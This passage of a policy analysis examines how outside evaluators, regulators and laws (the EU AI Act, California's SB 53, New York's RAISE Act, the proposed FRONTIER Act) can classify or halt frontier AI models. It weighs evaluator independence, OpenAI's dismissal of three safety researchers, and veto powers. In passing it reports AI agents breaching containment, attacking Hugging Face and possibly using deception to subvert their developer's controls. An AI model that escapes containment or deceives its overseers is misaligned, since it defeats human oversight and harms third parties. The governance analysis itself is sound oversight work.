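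Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. According to Tom's Guide, they have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore fails the Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the evaluation, says independence is critical. But a harsh report from Faculty could make work awkward for Accenture colleagues who help clients use Claude.

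Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with paying its own evaluator and thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful included payment from a common fund and random assignment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted random assignment, since each still chooses its own evaluators.

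It is less clear who pays for the rest of OpenAI's programme. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers will be its main readers. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that OpenAI might want to buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

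Evaluators can set some rules for themselves. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. These rules can't stop a company from withholding a document or choosing a different evaluator next time.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak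 believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, though she did not attribute her own dismissal to contact with evaluators.

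OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the three had described. They also said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company gave no further details, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

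Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from the investigation. The two sides may agree on some of the facts, because a researcher could sincerely think that sharing a document was part of his job and still break a rule by sharing it. One of Balesni's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but six weeks later OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, though for a narrower review than METR had proposed.

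Whoever was right, seeing three colleagues leave might discourage the remaining staff from reporting problems. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though he is hardly a neutral witness. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with him, so the company would learn his identity before he could tell them what he knows. Private interviews, requested by METR and in the Evaluator Forum's letter, would remove much of this risk.

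### Whether evaluators should have a veto

An evaluator with a veto who concluded that a model was escaping its controls could stop the work without persuading managers who had a deadline to meet. The company could not continue the training run while it disputed the wording of the finding. It would also have a stronger reason to fix problems early, much as Gujarat's most polluting plants cut their pollution when they expected the regulator to act on an accurate report.

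Evaluators may not know enough to use a veto well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said tests become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of agents. An evaluator with a veto would therefore order many unnecessary stops. The same objection applies to the company's managers, who must use the same weak evidence to decide whether to proceed and who gain more from going ahead.

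A veto would also give the company more reason to capture the evaluator. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the reward needed to keep an overseer honest is k × D, where D is the firm's gain from his silence. To use invented figures, suppose that a critical report would cost an AI company $10 million in extra work and lost business, while a veto that delayed a model by a month would cost it $500 million. At k = 0.1, the reward needed would rise from $1 million to $50 million. METR and Redwood moderated their language even when they could only publish.

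Evaluators might fear liability more than temptation. If six people from a nonprofit could have stopped a model and did not, anyone it later harmed might sue them as well as the company. The company might also sue them over a halt that turned out to be unnecessary. In its letter, the Evaluator Forum already asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits for evaluators who only publish. Evaluators who approve releases also have a stake in having been right, and may find it harder to criticise a model they approved.

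Companies could respond to a veto by giving evaluators less access. They admit evaluators voluntarily and choose which ones, so an evaluator who demanded a veto might lose the job to a more accommodating one. The public would then lose that evaluator's report without gaining a way to halt the work. This is a strong reason for evaluators not to insist on a veto on their own, though it would be much weaker if the law required companies to give access.

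A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. An evaluator could raise an event's category or stop the activity for 72 hours, as long as a field officer's order lasts off Newfoundland, and the company's board committee would then have to confirm or lift the hold. In the example above, three days would cost the company about $50 million instead of $500 million, so k × D falls to $5 million. If any one of several evaluators could order the hold, the company would have to win over all of them to prevent it. Most of the liability should stay with the company because the committee would make the final decision. As with any hold that expires, the 72 hours should start only when the evaluator has the requested records. At OpenAI the decision could go to the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic would probably have to use its board's safety and risk committee, because its trust cannot stop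 anything directly.

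## What the law lets governments and auditors stop

A company cannot replace its regulator the way it can replace an outside evaluator who asks for too much power. Since August 2026, European Union officials have had the legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market, though they have not publicly used it. US state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose information. No US federal law requires a review before release, but in June 2026 the federal government cut off access to a leading model for about 18 days.

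### How the European Commission can stop a model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the stricter rules bind any company that has used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. On August 2 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

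This classification has only two levels, so a model already under the stricter rules cannot be moved to a higher one, however dangerous it turns out to be. OpenAI's own framework, by contrast, has a separate "critical" level.

A panel of independent scientists can press for a model to be reclassified. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons, and at least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. One worried expert in Boisjoly's position would therefore first have to win majority support on the panel, and the Commission would still decide whether to act.

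The AI Office may next evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal which tests the evaluators ran. These terms are stronger than those OpenAI gave its four assessors, but they cover only access to the model and not the staff's conversations about it.

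The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

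The implementing regulation, which entered into force on August 10, provides a faster route, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, and these can include keeping a model off the market. This power comes closest to an independent safety officer's halt, but to use it the Commission must find both a risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act by the company. If a model is dangerous but its developer seems to have followed every rule, officials would have to use the slower route through Article 93.

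The slower route can also end in a negotiated agreement. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before asking for any measure, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This may fix a problem sooner than a court case would, but negotiation is also how the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission came to accept a later shutdown date for Davis-Besse. The European rules at least let the Commission reopen fine proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or they prove ineffective.

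A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and may see the documents behind them. When the Commission asks for other measures, the company also has procedural rights taken from EU market surveillance law, according to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which do not normally suspend the decision while they hear the case. A halt would therefore usually stay in force during the appeal, as a stop order does on a Newfoundland oil platform.

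### Models that never reach the market

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in these powers. The duties to report serious incidents and to secure a model apply once the model is on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said the main driver of the attack was an internal research model it had never placed on the market.

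The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. It also exempts models made solely for scientific research. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) weighs these exemptions against several arguments that the Act covers internal use, and considers the question open. One argument is that a company may put a system "into service" by using it itself. Another is that the Act applies when people in the EU use a system's output.

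The Commission has taken a position between the two. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry thinks the law is unclear about incidents during development, according to VietnamPlus' *OpenAI và Anthropic phải giải trình về sự cố an ninh mạng*.

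Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, its authority over a test would begin only once the model had escaped. The Commission could then punish the company and demand changes, but it could not have stopped the test on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let it continue. Withdrawal and recall would also have little effect on a model that has no outside users.

### What the Commission has done so far

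The Commission has so far publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

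On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic then received more questions rather than a recall. The scientific panel, whose members took office in June, held a special meeting on October 9 and contributed to these requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account of the panel's work mentions no qualified alert.

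On November 6, nearly four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office was still trying to find out how many such incidents there had been, and it sent both companies another round of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that officials lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

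It would be unfair to call this capture or timidity yet, because the powers were only three months old and Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. But the sequence of questions, evaluation, dialogue and request, which suits a model that will be on sale for a year, is too slow for one that is attacking someone now. The Commission has not shown how quickly it could use the urgent route.

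### American state laws: publishing, reporting and auditing

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model, or begun to, with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties fall on those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Kodama and Chen, these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries cover internal use that may fall outside the European law, but California officials can only read them.

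No California official can raise a model's risk category or halt its release under SB 53. The company classifies the model under its own framework. But the law makes that framework binding, so the state can enforce a written promise to pause at a certain level of danger, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a pause would cost a company $50 million, breaking the promise and paying one penalty would be far cheaper. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, as Not For Private Gain says OpenAI did in its governance framework.

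SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, so it would probably count only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls. The law excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

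New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California's law and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise very similar. Much of the damage at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, so even a report filed on time under the New York rule could have arrived after the attack was over.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. An audit can catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, which disclosure alone may miss. But annual audits are a poor way to stop a test that goes wrong between them, unless an earlier audit found the weakness and the company fixed it.

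State officials can use other laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported in October that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A court can order a company to stop a practice, but the states would first have to persuade a judge that the law forbids it. The FTC's demands are part of an investigation and do not halt anything.

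### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive against Fable 5, which Anthropic had just launched. The directive effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, although export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told administration officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations of Fable 5. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal article whose headline attributes the crackdown to talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive.

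The executive branch therefore made the decision on a tip from a company, without a systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. The government lifted the restrictions after about 18 days. It did not explain its decision or say what had changed to make the model safe.

A short hold could still have been right. If a newly found jailbreak might help someone carry out a serious attack, suspending the model while engineers investigate can easily pass the stopping threshold. But the government published no estimate of the danger and no condition for lifting the order, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a false stop, or whether Anthropic fixed the fault or merely waited.

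Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and he asks whether the administration wanted to punish Anthropic after the company fell out with the Department of War. As evidence of similarity, he compares how well the two models write software, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. Still, suspicions of unequal treatment are hard to rebut when the government gives no reasons.

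The suspension came soon after press reports in May of a federal review of models before release. That review turned out to be voluntary. Sexton, citing a White House order of June 2, says companies may submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and may stop whenever they like. CAISI's budget is $15 million. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary, so it gave no official a new power to stop a model.

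### The FRONTIER Act bill

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create a statutory power to halt models. As Sexton describes it, the government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

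That last provision would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state laws cannot stop that stage in advance and, by the Commission's own account, neither can the European law. The bill also separates the person who recognises the danger from the person who can act on it. This protects a company from an auditor who is too easily alarmed, but it delays action, and the Secretary serves a president who may want the model released or may be angry with its developer.

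Sexton's main criticism is that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block it. An auditor has to report an emergency, but if the auditor just isn't sure that the model is safe, the release still goes ahead.

| | Who can raise the category | Who can halt | Stage | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, sometimes after an alert from the panel | The Commission | Entering or already on the market; internal use disputed | Questions only |
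| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | No state official | None | No halt power to use |
| US export controls | No formal category | The federal executive | After release, in the case of Fable 5 | Yes, for about 18 days |
| FRONTIER Act bill | A licensed auditor can report an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | Development or after release | Not law |

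### The case for a compulsory check before release

Sexton wants every frontier model to pass a review before the public can use it, as cars and medicines must. CAISI or licensed private auditors would decide only whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Decisions to block a release would expire and be reversible where possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and the intelligence agencies would share what they know. He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present budget.

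Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not decide alone how much risk is tolerable or whether a model has exceeded that level. They say government, universities and civil society should help set limits that include a margin of safety. Limits written in advance would make it easier to tell whether a reviewer had been captured.

Opponents of a government veto can object first to the **delay**. A drug may sell for decades, but developers often replace an AI model within months. If a model is useful for six months, a three-month review takes up half that time. Sexton accepts that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years, and proposes running evaluations throughout development so that little remains to do at the end. The EU's code of practice already recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days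 with a model before release, and a government review could take place during the same period. Without enough staff, however, the reviewers would either miss the deadline or approve models they had not properly examined.

**Political use** is the objection that Fable 5 illustrates best. Opponents cite the case as evidence of what an administration does with power over releases, while Sexton says it shows that the government already has a veto in practice, so Congress can only choose whether that veto has rules. He is right that defeating his proposal would leave export controls in place, but a routine power to refuse models would give officials many more chances to favour a friend. An independent commission might once have been the natural safeguard, but since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, a president can probably dismiss its members at will.

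A compulsory review could also give an **advantage to large firms**. If preparing for one cost $5 million, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10% for a company with sales of $50 million. SB 53 deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, but an exemption based on revenue also covers a small company with a dangerous model. Sexton would define the covered models by their capability and the scale of their training, and keep the process cheap enough not to deter competitors. A public fund could pay for small developers' reviews, so that the delay would be their only burden.

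The disagreement is sharpest over **open models**, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers may earn little from them and cannot offer access to a few trusted users first. Reviewers will refuse these models more often because nobody can recall one after publication, and users may turn to foreign open models that no American official has reviewed. Supporters of vetting can reply that a check before publication is more necessary for open models, because a halt cannot work afterward. A reviewer should accept less risk when a release is irreversible, but whether that justifies refusing a particular open model depends on how much it adds to what people can already download.

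A check at release would still have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Sexton's continuous evaluations might have detected the earlier escapes, but he proposes a block only at launch. Combining his review with the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would cover both stages.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the government would license the auditors and the AI companies would pay them. Some supporters favor this because private auditors working for the companies would have to balance safety against keeping American developers competitive. Sexton warns that the auditors could become rubber stamps. Evidence from Gujarat supports him, because certification did not keep pollution auditors there honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

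Two California bills have also dealt with who may act as an auditor. In its 2025 text, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A licence or register can keep out incompetent auditors, and the state can revoke a dishonest auditor's licence or registration. But a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor available. The annual audits in Illinois have the same weakness if the developer hires the auditor.

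In the EU, companies that signed the code of practice choose their own outside evaluators for routine checks, and may skip them for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it appoints the experts. It must consider any ownership, staff or resources the experts shared with AI developers, and any contracts between them, over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests. The company may object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides.

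This second arrangement is the closest in any of these laws to the Gujarat reform, although the Commission selects its experts rather than assigning them at random. It also faces Vaughan's dilemma, because the organisations that know the newest models best, including METR and Apollo Research, have recent agreements with the companies that made them. Those agreements will count against them when the Commission looks for independent experts. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel directly, and it can demand enough access for a newcomer to learn, but an urgent case may not allow the time a newcomer would need.
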